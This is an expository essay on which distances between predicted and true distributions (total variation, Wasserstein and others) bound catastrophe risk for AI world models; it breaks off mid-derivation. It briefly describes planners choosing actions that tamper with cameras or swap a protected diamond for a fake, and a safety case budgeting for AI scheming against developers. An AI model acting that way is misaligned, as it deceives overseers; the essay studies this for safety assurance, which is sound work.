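# Which distance between predicted and true outcome distributions matters for safety

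## What it means for a predictive model to be close enough

A predictive model assigns probabilities to future events, such as storms or insurance claims. AI researchers call it a world model if it takes an action or plan as input and returns probabilities for what would follow. An AI system can use a world model to compare plans before carrying any out. The probabilities will be somewhat inaccurate, and whether a decision based on them is still safe depends on how far off they are. Statisticians have many ways to measure this, which can give completely different results for the same model.

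Each possible outcome of an action has a true probability, and together these probabilities form the true distribution P. Nobody observes P itself, only single outcomes drawn from it. The model assigns its own probabilities to the same outcomes, which form the predicted distribution Q. Both P and Q depend on the action. Each outcome also has a loss, a number that is larger for worse outcomes. A catastrophe is an event, or subset of the outcomes, that the decision-maker would give up almost anything to avoid. Its true probability is p, and the probability the model gives it, called the nominal probability, is q.

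### Two families of distance

Most of the distances in use belong to one of two families. The first starts from test functions. A test function gives each outcome a number: a loss is one example, and so is the function that equals 1 on a catastrophe and 0 elsewhere, whose average is simply the catastrophe's probability. Choose a class F of test functions, and the integral probability metric (IPM) for that class is the largest gap between a test function's average under P and its average under Q:

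IPM(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |

Here E_P[f] is the average of f when outcomes follow P, and "sup" can be read as "the largest value". The choice of F determines which distance the IPM is. If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the IPM is total variation. If F contains all functions that change only slowly between similar outcomes, it is the Wasserstein distance. A bound on an IPM limits the error in the average of every function in F, but does not necessarily limit it for functions outside F.

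The second family, the f-divergences, compares the two distributions outcome by outcome through the ratio P/Q. Pick a convex function φ that is zero at 1, apply it to the ratio, and average the result under Q:

D(P, Q) = Σ Q(x) · φ( P(x) / Q(x) )

With φ(t) = t log t this is the KL divergence, and with φ(t) = (t − 1)² it is chi-squared. Both are infinite whenever P gives some probability to an outcome that Q rules out. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, proved that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that belongs to both families. So a guarantee in one family does not automatically carry over to the other.

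A small invented example makes the difference concrete. An action has three possible outcomes, and two models predict them.

| Outcome | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.899 | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| Minor damage | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.100 |
| Catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

Model B is ten times closer to the truth than model A if distance is the largest gap in the probability of any event (0.001 against 0.01). But if minor damage counts as a loss of 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of 10,000, the true average loss is 10.1. Model A predicts 10.11 and model B predicts 0.1, so B's error is a thousand times larger. B is also infinitely far from the truth by KL divergence, because it gives zero probability to a catastrophe that can happen. All three comparisons are correct, but they count different errors. Choosing a distance therefore means choosing which errors count, even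 when the reason for the choice is convenience.

### From accurate predictions to a good choice

Why should closeness in prediction make for good decisions at all? The basic link is a short piece of algebra. Write T(a) for the true average loss of plan a and M(a) for the average loss the model predicts. Suppose the two differ by at most e for every available plan. Let m be the plan that looks best in the model and b the plan that really is best. Then

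T(m) ≤ M(m) + e ≤ M(b) + e ≤ T(b) + 2e

The first and third steps use the model's accuracy on plans m and b, respectively. The second holds because m's predicted loss was no higher than b's. So the chosen plan's true loss is within 2e of the best plan's. *Approximate Planning*, a chapter of lecture notes on reinforcement learning, proves this for policies (rules that say what to do in each situation) and adds a term for a planner that fails to find the model's own optimum. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relies on the same argument for systems that learn from a fixed body of data. The gap can be as large as 2e. If one plan has true loss 0, another has true loss 2e, and the model predicts e for both, the planner may choose the worse one.

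The three steps of the chain together bound regret, which is how much worse the chosen plan does than the best available one. But a plan with low regret can still be terrible if every available plan is terrible. The first step alone matters most for safety. When the test function marks catastrophes, this step ensures that the true probability of catastrophe is at most the predicted probability plus e.

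If the loss belongs to the class F and the integral probability metric (IPM) between P and Q is at most e for every plan, then each plan's average losses under P and Q differ by at most e, as the rule requires. An f-divergence is computed from ratios of probabilities, so using it to bound the difference in average loss requires a further inequality.

The 2e rule requires an accurate value for every plan, and accuracy on average is no substitute. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write the rules of board games as code, which a search program used to plan its moves. The usual check accepts the code if it reproduces every move in a sample of randomly played games. In one game, he withheld a tiebreak that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of competently played ones. A model without the tiebreak could pass the check with 100% accuracy,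 and it agreed with the real game on at least 98% of the positions the planner visited. Yet the planner using it won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent planning with the true rules, whereas evenly matched players scored 49.5%. This result is consistent with the 2e rule, because the check averaged over positions, and the missing tiebreak made no difference in most of them. The 2e rule also covers the plans that random play almost never tries.

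### Proofs of safety inside a model

Some AI safety proposals depend heavily on this kind of closeness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure. It proposes a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not. In one example, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help make a pathogen, and the verifier has to show that the risk for a given sequence stays below a set bound.

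They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited.
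- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law.
- Level 5: no world model again, this time because the specification must hold in all possible worlds.

The question of distance arises at every level except level 5. At level 4, physics would ensure closeness within the domain where it is known to be accurate, though the framework's proponents note that even with perfect dynamics, one could not tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans without facts about human cells. At levels 1 to 3, someone has to establish closeness by evidence or audit.

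In the formal definition, the verifier takes only a policy and a world model as inputs. A proof that catastrophe has probability below one in a million therefore applies to the predicted distribution Q. What it implies about the true distribution P depends on how far P can be from Q.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. They reply that many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that executes complicated plans reliably, and such an AI could exist only if sufficiently accurate models can exist. This seems right, but it doesn't tell an overseer how to recognise an accurate model. They also point out that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Their most useful reply is that the model should represent its own uncertainty. In their definition, it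 may return a set of distributions, and the verifier has to establish safety under every one. If the true distribution P is in the set, the guarantee holds in reality.

One natural way to build such a set is to take Q together with every distribution within a fixed radius of it. The choice of distance then determines which distributions are in the set. In their simplest illustration, this choice is implicit. If the world model "is wrong with probability at most ε per step", they write, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Capping the probability of being wrong is a total-variation type of bound, and other readings of "nearly right" would not give this formula.

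Others doubt that anyone can assure that a learned model is close enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, describe what they call the dependability perspective, which holds that assurance requires an accurate model of the world. In self-driving cars and many other applications, a machine-learned perception system builds that model, and on this view nobody can assure its accuracy.

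In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that a starting prior and a fixed body of data jointly imply. Under stated assumptions, they bound the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, with danger measured by the posterior itself. They say their theorems leave open whether the posterior adequately accounts for the relevant hazards. The distance from Q to P therefore has two parts, the distance from the predictor to the posterior and the distance from the posterior to the truth. More computation can reduce the first, but reducing the second takes informative data, which may be scarce for a catastrophe that has never happened.

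### Accuracy and safety

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, partly because some failures arise outside the model. A well-calibrated predictor does not correct a badly specified cost function, and a delay in a robot's controls can turn a sound plan into a collision. No distance between P and Q measures such failures.

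Wang and colleagues also argue that a planner can report no violations of its safety constraints because its model omits the event that would violate them. They add that only a few prediction errors change the decision, and they call an error decision-critical if it alters a safety-relevant relation among the candidate plans, such as which plans are feasible, which looks safest, or how much risk the chosen plan appears to carry. Whether an error counts depends on the task, the planner and the plans under consideration, so the concept is good for diagnosing a particular system but harder to use as a guarantee in advance, when nobody knows which plans a future planner will consider. A distance is useful in that case because a bound that holds for every plan covers the decision-critical errors too, provided the distance gives the dangerous ones enough weight.

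### Which outcomes the distance covers

P and Q are distributions over some list of variables, and a distance between them covers only those variables. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary security building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A predictor uses the camera's footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some of those actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

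Suppose the predictor is perfect, so that P and Q over footage are identical for every plan and every distance between them is zero. Suppose also that after one plan, the footage shows the diamond in place with probability 0.99. The diamond might be safe with probability 0.99, or with probability 0 if the plan replaces it with a good fake. Both possibilities fit the same P and Q, because the footage does not determine whether the diamond is gone. With e equal to zero, the 2e rule guarantees the best-looking footage, but not that the diamond is safe.

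The same problem arises without a literal camera. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues) treats a language model as a predictor whose "camera" is the whole procedure that collected its training data, including how events in the world reach the internet and how the text is filtered. A user has no way to access anything that could never have entered the data.

More sensors help, and Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent ones. But they decline to rely on sensors against a system capable of sophisticated plans. Dropping variables can shrink the total variation distance or the KL divergence between two distributions but can never enlarge it. A small distance between predicted and true footage is therefore only a lower bound on the distance between predicted and true outcomes, and safety requires an upper bound.

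The obvious fix is to have the model predict where the diamond is, as well as what the camera shows. A guarantee about a catastrophe likewise requires the catastrophe itself to be among the predicted outcomes, whatever the sensors show. But people checking predictions about the diamond would need to know where it is in exactly the cases where the camera misleads them. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that assigns probabilities to plain-language statements about unobserved facts, and they concede that this only partly solves the problem.

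### A catastrophe at one in a billion

If a world model assigns a nominal probability of one in a billion to a catastrophe under some plan, is the plan acceptable?

For a sense of scale, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a company it calls RobotCorp. One claim in the case is that harms without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. Within that limit, the case allows 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and for scheming, in which an AI covertly works against its developers.

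If the limit on the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 40,000, the true probability would reach it at 25,000 times the model's figure, a difference of only about 0.000025. An overseer who has established that P lies within some radius of Q still has to work out how large p could be inside that radius, and the same numerical radius can give very different answers depending on which distance is used.

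## Total variation and losses with a known maximum

A radius is easiest to interpret when the distance is total variation (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of | P(A) − Q(A) |

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no possible outcome in common. Two other formulas give the same number.

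### Three ways to compute it

Suppose a model predicts how a drone delivery will end (the numbers are invented):

| Outcome | P (true) | Q (predicted) | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Late | 0.08 | 0.06 | +0.02 |
| Lost | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

The event with the largest gap is "late or lost", which has true probability 0.10 and predicted probability 0.07, so TV is 0.03. This event contains exactly the outcomes that are more likely under P than under Q, so adding or removing an outcome would shrink the gap.

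The same number is half of the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Here the sum is 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06, and half of that is 0.03. We halve the sum because it counts the misplaced probability twice. Both columns sum to 1, so any probability missing from one outcome in Q is assigned to other outcomes.

The last formula uses a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs draws from P with draws from Q. TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two draws differ. Valiant and Wootters (2025) prove this in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* by constructing the best coupling. For the drone, the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome is 0.90, 0.06 and 0.01, which add up to 0.97. With probability 0.97, the best coupling draws one outcome in those proportions and uses it for both members of the pair. With the remaining probability of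 0.03, the draw from Q is "on time", and the draw from P is "late" two times out of three and "lost" otherwise. This reproduces each column of the table, and the draws differ with probability 0.03. No coupling can do better, because the probability that both draws equal a given outcome is at most the smaller of that outcome's two probabilities.

The coupling gives a precise meaning to "wrong with probability at most ε", the phrase Dalrymple and colleagues used in their illustration. If we could draw the real and predicted outcomes jointly from this coupling, they would match for 97 in 100 deliveries.

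Definitions of total variation (TV) differ by a factor of two. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) uses the halved sum but notes that some authors define TV as twice that. In *Some thoughts on Le Cam's statistical decision theory* (Pollard, 2000), TV is the full L1 distance and runs from 0 to 2. *RECREG* (2026), which concerns safety in reinforcement learning, calls the halved sum the "L1-distance". If TV is the halved sum and L1 is the full sum, then L1 = 2 × TV. Putting a halved figure into a formula written for the full L1 distance is dangerous because the resulting error bound is half as large as it should be.

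A world model has a different Q for every situation and action, so a single radius has to cover the least accurate one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore uses half the largest L1 distance over all situations and actions as the radius.

### The guarantee for bounded losses

If a loss lies between 0 and B for every outcome, then

| E_P[loss] − E_Q[loss] | ≤ B × TV(P, Q)

Under the best coupling of the two distributions, the paired outcomes differ with probability TV. Their losses are equal when the outcomes agree and differ by at most B otherwise, so the expected losses differ by at most B × TV.

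*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the same bound from the definition of TV in terms of events. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 equals the probability that the loss exceeds t, averaged over thresholds t from 0 to 1. Since "the loss exceeds t" is an event, its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most TV for each threshold, so the average losses differ by at most TV.

Suppose a late delivery costs 1 and a lost drone costs 10. The true average loss is 0.28 and the predicted one is 0.16. The error of 0.12 is well within the ceiling of 10 × 0.03 = 0.30. Now suppose lateness also costs 10, perhaps because the parcel is a donor organ. The averages become 1.0 and 0.7, and the error is exactly 0.30. In general, a loss of B on the outcomes that are likelier under P, and 0 on the rest, always reaches the ceiling. (Only the width of the range matters. A loss between −5 and 5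 has B = 10, because adding a constant shifts both averages equally.)

This explains why damage model B did worse than model A earlier, despite its smaller TV. With losses of up to 10,000, the error can be at most 10 for B and 100 for A. B's error was at its maximum, while A's was far below its maximum because A was wrong about minor damage, which had a small loss. A's maximum is high because it also covers a loss function that assigns minor damage a loss of 10,000.

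If TV is at most r for every available plan, this bound and the 2e rule together limit the chosen plan's regret to at most 2Br. The true probability of any catastrophe is then at most q + r.

### When nobody knows which loss will matter

A developer who already knows the loss function doesn't need a small TV. The model only has to predict the average of that one loss correctly, even if its other predictions are poor. But a general-purpose world model will have users whose losses its developer can't list in advance. TV is the natural criterion for them, because for some loss between 0 and 1, the error in expected loss equals the TV. Keeping the error within e for every such loss therefore requires a TV of at most e.

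The statistician Lucien Le Cam built a theory of statistical evidence on the same idea. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives an accessible account. An "experiment" in this theory is a family of distributions, one for each possible state of the world, and the statistician sees a draw from the distribution for the actual state. As an example, Mariucci asks whether a physicist would learn more about the half-life of carbon-14 by counting the disintegrations in two hours or by measuring how long a million disintegrations take.

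An older definition, from David Blackwell, calls experiment E more informative than F if, for every bounded loss, any decision rule based on F has a counterpart based on E that does at least as well in every state. Many pairs of experiments are not comparable in this sense, because each is better for some purpose. Le Cam replaced the yes-or-no comparison with a number, the deficiency of E relative to F:

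δ(E, F) = inf over K of sup over states θ of TV( K·E_θ , F_θ )

K is any procedure, possibly random, that turns an observation from E into an imitation of one from F without using the true state. The deficiency δ(E, F) is the worst-case error of the best imitation. Le Cam proved in 1964 that for any loss between 0 and 1 and any decision rule based on F, there is a rule based on E whose expected loss is higher by at most δ(E, F) in every state, apart from an arbitrarily small margin.

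Zichang Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, states the result as an equality. The deficiency equals the largest amount by which the best expected payoff with F can exceed the best expected payoff with E, over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. Wang notes that without a fixed payoff scale, multiplying the payoffs could make any positive gap arbitrarily large. This result therefore also requires a known maximum.

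When both experiments have the same possible observations, K can leave them unchanged, so the deficiency is never more than the largest TV over the states, and it can be much less. A simulator that reports temperatures in Fahrenheit may have a TV of 1 from a thermometer in Celsius but a deficiency of 0, since anyone can convert the readings. The deficiency is the right quantity for someone who wants to replace real tests with simulated ones and can reinterpret the output, but not for a planner that uses Q as given. If a model always swapped the probabilities of "safe" and "catastrophe", a user who knew about the swap could undo it and lose no information, but the model would be disastrous for a planner that didn't.

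### What a tester can conclude from a summary

Dropping variables can never increase TV, and neither can any other processing of the outcomes, such as rounding, merging or adding noise. This is because if we apply the same processing, with the same random choices, to both members of a coupled pair, the outputs agree whenever the inputs do.

Merging outcomes can lower TV, though. If a tester records only whether the drone was lost, the true and predicted probabilities of loss are 0.02 and 0.01, so TV falls to 0.01. If the tester records only whether it was on time, TV stays at 0.03. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, uses the general result that TV is preserved exactly when all outcomes are merged into two groups, those more likely under P than under the predicted distribution and the rest. One yes-or-no question is therefore always enough to measure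 the full TV, but a tester who doesn't know P won't know which question to ask.

Summaries can therefore disprove a claimed radius but give little evidence for it, as with the SmartVault's footage. Suppose a developer claims a radius of 0.01 and a tester establishes that the model's probability of late delivery is off by 0.02. The claim is false, whatever else the model gets right. If the predicted and true probabilities match, the tester has learned very little about the radius.

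In the other direction, a radius established for detailed outcomes also holds for every summary of them. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) deliberately use summaries. They compress a continuous environment into a small discrete model that verification software can handle, and measure the distance after compression. They also require the compression to preserve the labels on states, such as a label marking failure. This requirement makes the coarse distance relevant to safety, because failure is still an event in the compressed model.

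TV also limits how well anyone can tell the model from reality. If P and Q are equally likely to have produced a set of outcomes, the best possible guess about which one did is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the distance between the two distributions of the whole set (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026, *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*). For a single drone delivery that is 51.5%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

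### Rare events and repeated use

The guarantee's main weakness for safety is that it is additive. With a radius of 0.001 and a nominal probability of one in a billion, the true probability of catastrophe can be as high as about one in a thousand. Lowering the nominal probability further would barely lower this bound. RobotCorp's limit was 1 in 40,000, so a TV radius above 0.000025 could not show that it met this limit, however small the nominal probability. A later section compares other distances on this point.

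Relying on the model many times makes this harder. Suppose each use has a TV of e and the uses are independent. In the best coupling, model and reality agree on any one use with probability 1 − e, and on all N uses with probability (1 − e)^N. The TV between the two distributions of the whole record is therefore at most

1 − (1 − e)^N

With e = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, 1 − (1 − e)^N is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.632. So a model that is almost indistinguishable from reality on one use can still be badly wrong about the combined record of 10,000 uses.

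Kontorovich gives a case that reaches this figure. An event has true probability 1/n and predicted probability 0 on each use, and the model is used n times. If the event is a catastrophe and n is 10,000, the true chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%, while the predicted chance is zero.

He pairs this with a case in which the same per-use error is nearly harmless. A coin lands heads with probability 0.50005 and the model predicts 0.49995. The TV per toss is again 0.0001, but over 10,000 tosses it is at most 0.01. So the single-use TV does not determine the TV of repeated use. Avital and colleagues give a formula, accurate up to a constant factor, that accounts for the difference. For an event with probabilities p and q, the distance over n uses is roughly the smallest of

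1,  n|p − q|  and  √n |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))

For the coin, the last denominator is 1 and the distance grows only with the square root of n. When p and q are both tiny, that denominator is also tiny and the distance grows much faster, so errors about rare events build up fastest.

Errors about the rare catastrophe are also easier to detect than errors about the coin. With 10,000 recorded outcomes, the best guess about whether P or Q produced them is right about 82% of the time for the catastrophe and at most 50.5% of the time for the coin. But relying on recorded outcomes is a bad way to find the error, because it can mean waiting for a catastrophe to happen.

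The growth affects only losses that depend on the record as a whole, such as whether a catastrophe ever happens. If the losses simply add up and each is at most 10, the expected total over 10,000 uses is off by at most 10,000 × 10 × 0.0001 = 10, out of a possible 100,000. Per use, the bound is the same as before. (The calculation also assumes independent uses. Successive steps of a single plan are not independent, since an early error changes the situations that come later.)

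### Losses without a maximum, and near misses

If the loss has no maximum, a small TV does not limit the error in the average loss. Gibbs and Su cite an example from the mathematician Richard Dudley. Suppose the true loss is n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, and the model predicts a loss of 0 with certainty. TV is then 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the true average loss stays at 1 and the predicted average stays at 0. If the rare loss is n² instead, the error in the average grows without limit while TV still goes to zero. An analyst can restore the guarantee by capping the loss at some B, but the guarantee then covers only the capped loss. If the damage could be any size, choosing B requires deciding how bad it can get, and TV does not help with that decision.

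TV can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a model predicts that a robot arm will stop at exactly 500 mm, and the arm always stops at exactly 501 mm. The two distributions share no outcome, so TV is 1, the same as if the arm had stopped a metre away. Delgrange and colleagues note that TV equals the Wasserstein distance when any two different outcomes count as one unit apart, so an error of a millimetre counts as much as an error of a kilometre. For the same reason, a model that returns a finite list of simulated scenarios has a TV of 1 from any continuous distribution, no matter how many scenarios it lists or how realistic they are.

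Rounding positions to the nearest centimetre would usually fix this, though two positions a millimetre apart can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Sometimes a TV of 1 is the right answer. If a blade touches skin at 501 mm and misses it at 500, the one-millimetre difference determines the loss, and a criterion meant to cover every bounded loss has to allow for such cases. In most physical settings, though, nearby outcomes have similar losses, and someone who knows this can use a distance that is small when predicted outcomes are close to the true ones.

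## Wasserstein distance and other distances built from test functions

The Wasserstein distance W1 reflects how far predictions are from the truth as well as how often they are wrong. If the predicted distribution Q is sand spread over the possible outcomes, with more sand on more likely outcomes, W1 is the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to take the shape of the true distribution P. For the robot arm that always stopped 1 mm past its predicted position, W1 is 1 mm. If the arm had stopped a metre away, W1 would be 1,000 mm, although TV is 1 in both cases.

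A plan for moving the sand is a coupling, because it pairs each predicted outcome with the real outcomes that receive its probability. Write d(x, y) for the ground metric, the distance between two single outcomes. Then

W1(P, Q) = min over couplings of E[ d(X, Y) ]

where X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the theory to Gaspard Monge in 1781 and to Leonid Kantorovich, who formalised it in 1942.

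Suppose a model predicts how far from a barrier a delivery vehicle will stop (the numbers are invented):

| Clearance | P (true) | Q (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (contact) | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 2 m | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Q has 0.10 too much probability at 2 m. Moving 0.09 of it to 1 m and 0.01 to the barrier turns Q into P, and moves the probability 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11 m on average. No plan can move it less, because the average clearance is 1.80 m under Q and 1.69 m under P, and an average can't fall by 0.11 m unless the probability moves at least that far on average.

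### The guarantee for losses with a limited slope

The same reasoning works for any loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance. For every coupling,

E_P[loss] − E_Q[loss] = E[ loss(X) − loss(Y) ] ≤ L × E[ d(X, Y) ]

The cheapest coupling gives the best bound, and swapping P and Q gives the other direction, so

| E_P[loss] − E_Q[loss] | ≤ L × W1(P, Q)

By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, this bound can't be improved. W1 equals the largest gap between averages under P and Q over all functions with slope at most 1, which makes it an integral probability metric. Kuhn and colleagues explain the link with a contractor who offers to move the sand by buying it from the owner where Q places it and selling it back where P places it. The owner accepts only if the price difference on every route is at most the cost of carrying the sand herself. For W1, the contractor needs only one price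 list, in which prices change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the largest possible profit equals the owner's lowest cost of moving the sand herself.

Suppose each metre of clearance short of 2 m costs 50 euros in extra manoeuvring. The true average loss is 15.50 euros and the predicted one is 10 euros, so the error is exactly 50 × 0.11 = 5.50 euros. Now suppose instead that the loss is zero until the last metre before the barrier, then rises steadily to 50 euros at contact. The loss still changes by at most 50 euros per metre, but the error is only 0.50 euros.

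If W1 is at most w for every available plan, the 2e rule limits regret to 2Lw. Unlike the TV bound, this bound doesn't require a maximum loss. In Dudley's example of a loss that grows as it becomes rarer, W1 stays at 1, which is exactly the error in the average loss. The bound does require that the loss grow no faster than the distance. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) shows that if the loss grows faster, as the square of an unbounded distance does, the worst average loss among all distributions within any given radius of Q is infinite.

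For a finite set of outcomes, Gibbs and Su prove that W1 is at least TV times the shortest distance between two different outcomes and at most TV times the longest. For the vehicle, W1 is therefore between 0.10 and 0.20 m. A continuous scale has no shortest distance between outcomes, so W1 can be tiny while TV is 1. For example, a list of simulated scenarios can be close to a continuous distribution in W1 even though the TV between them is 1.

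### A safety margin around the catastrophe

The test function for a catastrophe jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between safe and catastrophic outcomes, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Suppose a vehicle always hits a pedestrian and the model always predicts that it will stop 1 mm short. W1 is then 1 mm, while the nominal probability of a collision q is 0 and the true probability p is 1. If the predicted gap were 1 micrometre instead, W1 would shrink to 1 micrometre, but q and p would stay the same.

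This failure depends on the model predicting a very near miss, so a guarantee that also counts near misses can survive. Let A be the catastrophe, and let A_r be A widened by r, which means A together with every outcome within distance r of it. For any r above zero,

P(A) ≤ Q(A_r) + W1(P, Q) / r

To see why, take the cheapest coupling. Whenever the real outcome is in A, either the predicted outcome paired with it is in A_r or the two are more than r apart. The first case has probability at most Q(A_r). The second has probability at most W1/r, because otherwise the average distance between the pairs would exceed W1. (This is Markov's inequality. Gibbs and Su use it to compare W1 with the Prokhorov distance, in which a single number serves as both the margin and the extra probability.)

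The number r acts as a safety margin. Suppose a model returns 1,000 equally likely simulated runs of a vehicle passing a pedestrian. The four closest pass at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, and the rest at 1 m or more. No run hits the pedestrian, so q is zero. Suppose also that W1, measured in clearance, is at most 1 mm. With a margin of 0.5 m, the four runs within the margin contribute 0.004 to the bound and the W1 term adds 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the true probability of a collision is at most 0.006. With a margin of 0.1 m, no runs fall within the margin, but the W1 term rises to 0.01, which gives a looser bound. The margin that gives the tightest bound therefore depends on the plan.

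A ramp function that equals 1 on A and falls steadily to 0 at distance r gives a better bound. Its slope is 1/r and it is never below the catastrophe's test function, so P(A) is at most the ramp's average under Q plus W1/r. With r = 0.5 m, the four closest runs contribute 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which lowers the bound to 0.0012 + 0.002 = 0.0032. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the ramp bound with the best r is exact, so no smaller bound holds for every P within distance W1 of Q. They also show that if Q is spread smoothly enough, the worst-case probability of A equals the model's probability of a suitably widened A. One of their applications is the probability that an insurer's reserves run out.

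*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes the worst case directly. An average shift of 1 mm over 1,000 runs allows 1 m of total movement. In the worst distribution, this movement goes first to the runs closest to hitting the pedestrian. Moving the three closest runs into the pedestrian uses 0.9 m, and the remaining 0.1 m moves a fifth of the fourth run's probability, so 3.2 runs in 1,000 end in a collision. A plan therefore meets a limit on the probability of catastrophe whenever moving that fraction of the runs into the unsafe set would require an average shift, taken over all runs, of at least the radius.

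RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 40,000 corresponds to a fortieth of one run. Moving that much probability by 0.2 m adds only 5 micrometres to W1, so W1 could be no larger than that. If every run passed at least a metre away, the requirement would relax to 25 micrometres, which is still far stricter than any realistic model of traffic could meet. The requirement is this strict because W1 is an average, and a large error adds very little to an average if it is rare enough. A later section compares how much probability each distance allows far from the predicted outcomes. The method is practical for less demanding limits, and *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) uses a W1 radius around sampled data to set a robot's safety constraints.

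### Penalising large displacements

Higher-order Wasserstein distances give large displacements more weight. For order k, average the k-th power of the distance, minimise over couplings and take the k-th root. Markov's inequality then gives

P(A) ≤ Q(A_r) + ( W_k(P, Q) / r )^k

With W2 at 1 mm and a margin of 0.5 m, the second term is 0.000004, compared with 0.002 for W1 at the same distance. The bound is then mostly Q(A_r), which a planner can reduce by choosing plans with more clearance. But claiming that W2 is at most 1 mm is stronger than claiming the same of W1. For example, if one outcome in a million is off by a metre and the rest are exact, W1 is 0.001 mm and W2 is 1 mm.

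All these bounds rely on limiting the probability that a pair is more than r apart. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives Volker Strassen's result that the smallest such probability, over all couplings, equals the largest value of P(B) − Q(B_r) over all events B, where B_r is the set of outcomes within r of B. So for an unknown catastrophe, the bounds lose precision only by using an average to estimate how many pairs are more than r apart.

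The limiting case is W-infinity, the smallest maximum displacement that any coupling can achieve. If W-infinity is at most r, then

P(A) ≤ Q(A_r)

with no added term. For the 1,000 runs, a W-infinity below 0.2 m would rule out a collision completely. If the model gives the widened catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, the true probability is no higher. *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems* (2020) describes the corresponding worst case for a finite dataset, in which each data point moves by at most the radius.

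The premise is correspondingly hard to establish. An error of one metre makes W-infinity one metre, whether its probability is one in a million or one in a trillion. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that W-infinity is infinite if no coupling keeps the displacements below some finite limit. Such rare errors are hard to rule out with data, but physical limits sometimes bound their size. Nobody runs faster than about 13 m/s, so a model that predicts a pedestrian will stay put for the next tenth of a second is off by at most 1.3 m.

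### The ground metric carries the safety judgement

Clearance was a convenient ground metric because the catastrophe was at one end of its scale. But many world models predict images or text, and the obvious distances between them measure differences in appearance.

Suppose a model predicts the display of a hospital infusion pump, and the ground metric is the fraction of pixels that differ. The model always predicts "1.0", but the display always reads "10", a fatal dose. If the only difference is a decimal point that takes up 4 of 10,000 pixels, W1 and W-infinity are both 0.0004. Yet the model's probability of a fatal dose, q, is 0, when the true probability, p, is 1.

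The inequalities still hold but are useless here. The loss rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.0004, so L is 2,500 and L × W1 is 1. A margin wide enough to help would widen the set of catastrophic outcomes to include the harmless display. Someone who doesn't check L may mistake a W1 of 0.0004 for evidence of an excellent model.

One remedy is to add a penalty K to the distance whenever exactly one of the two outcomes is a catastrophe. The catastrophe's test function then changes by 1 only over distances of at least K, so its slope is at most 1/K and

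| p − q | ≤ W1(P, Q) / K

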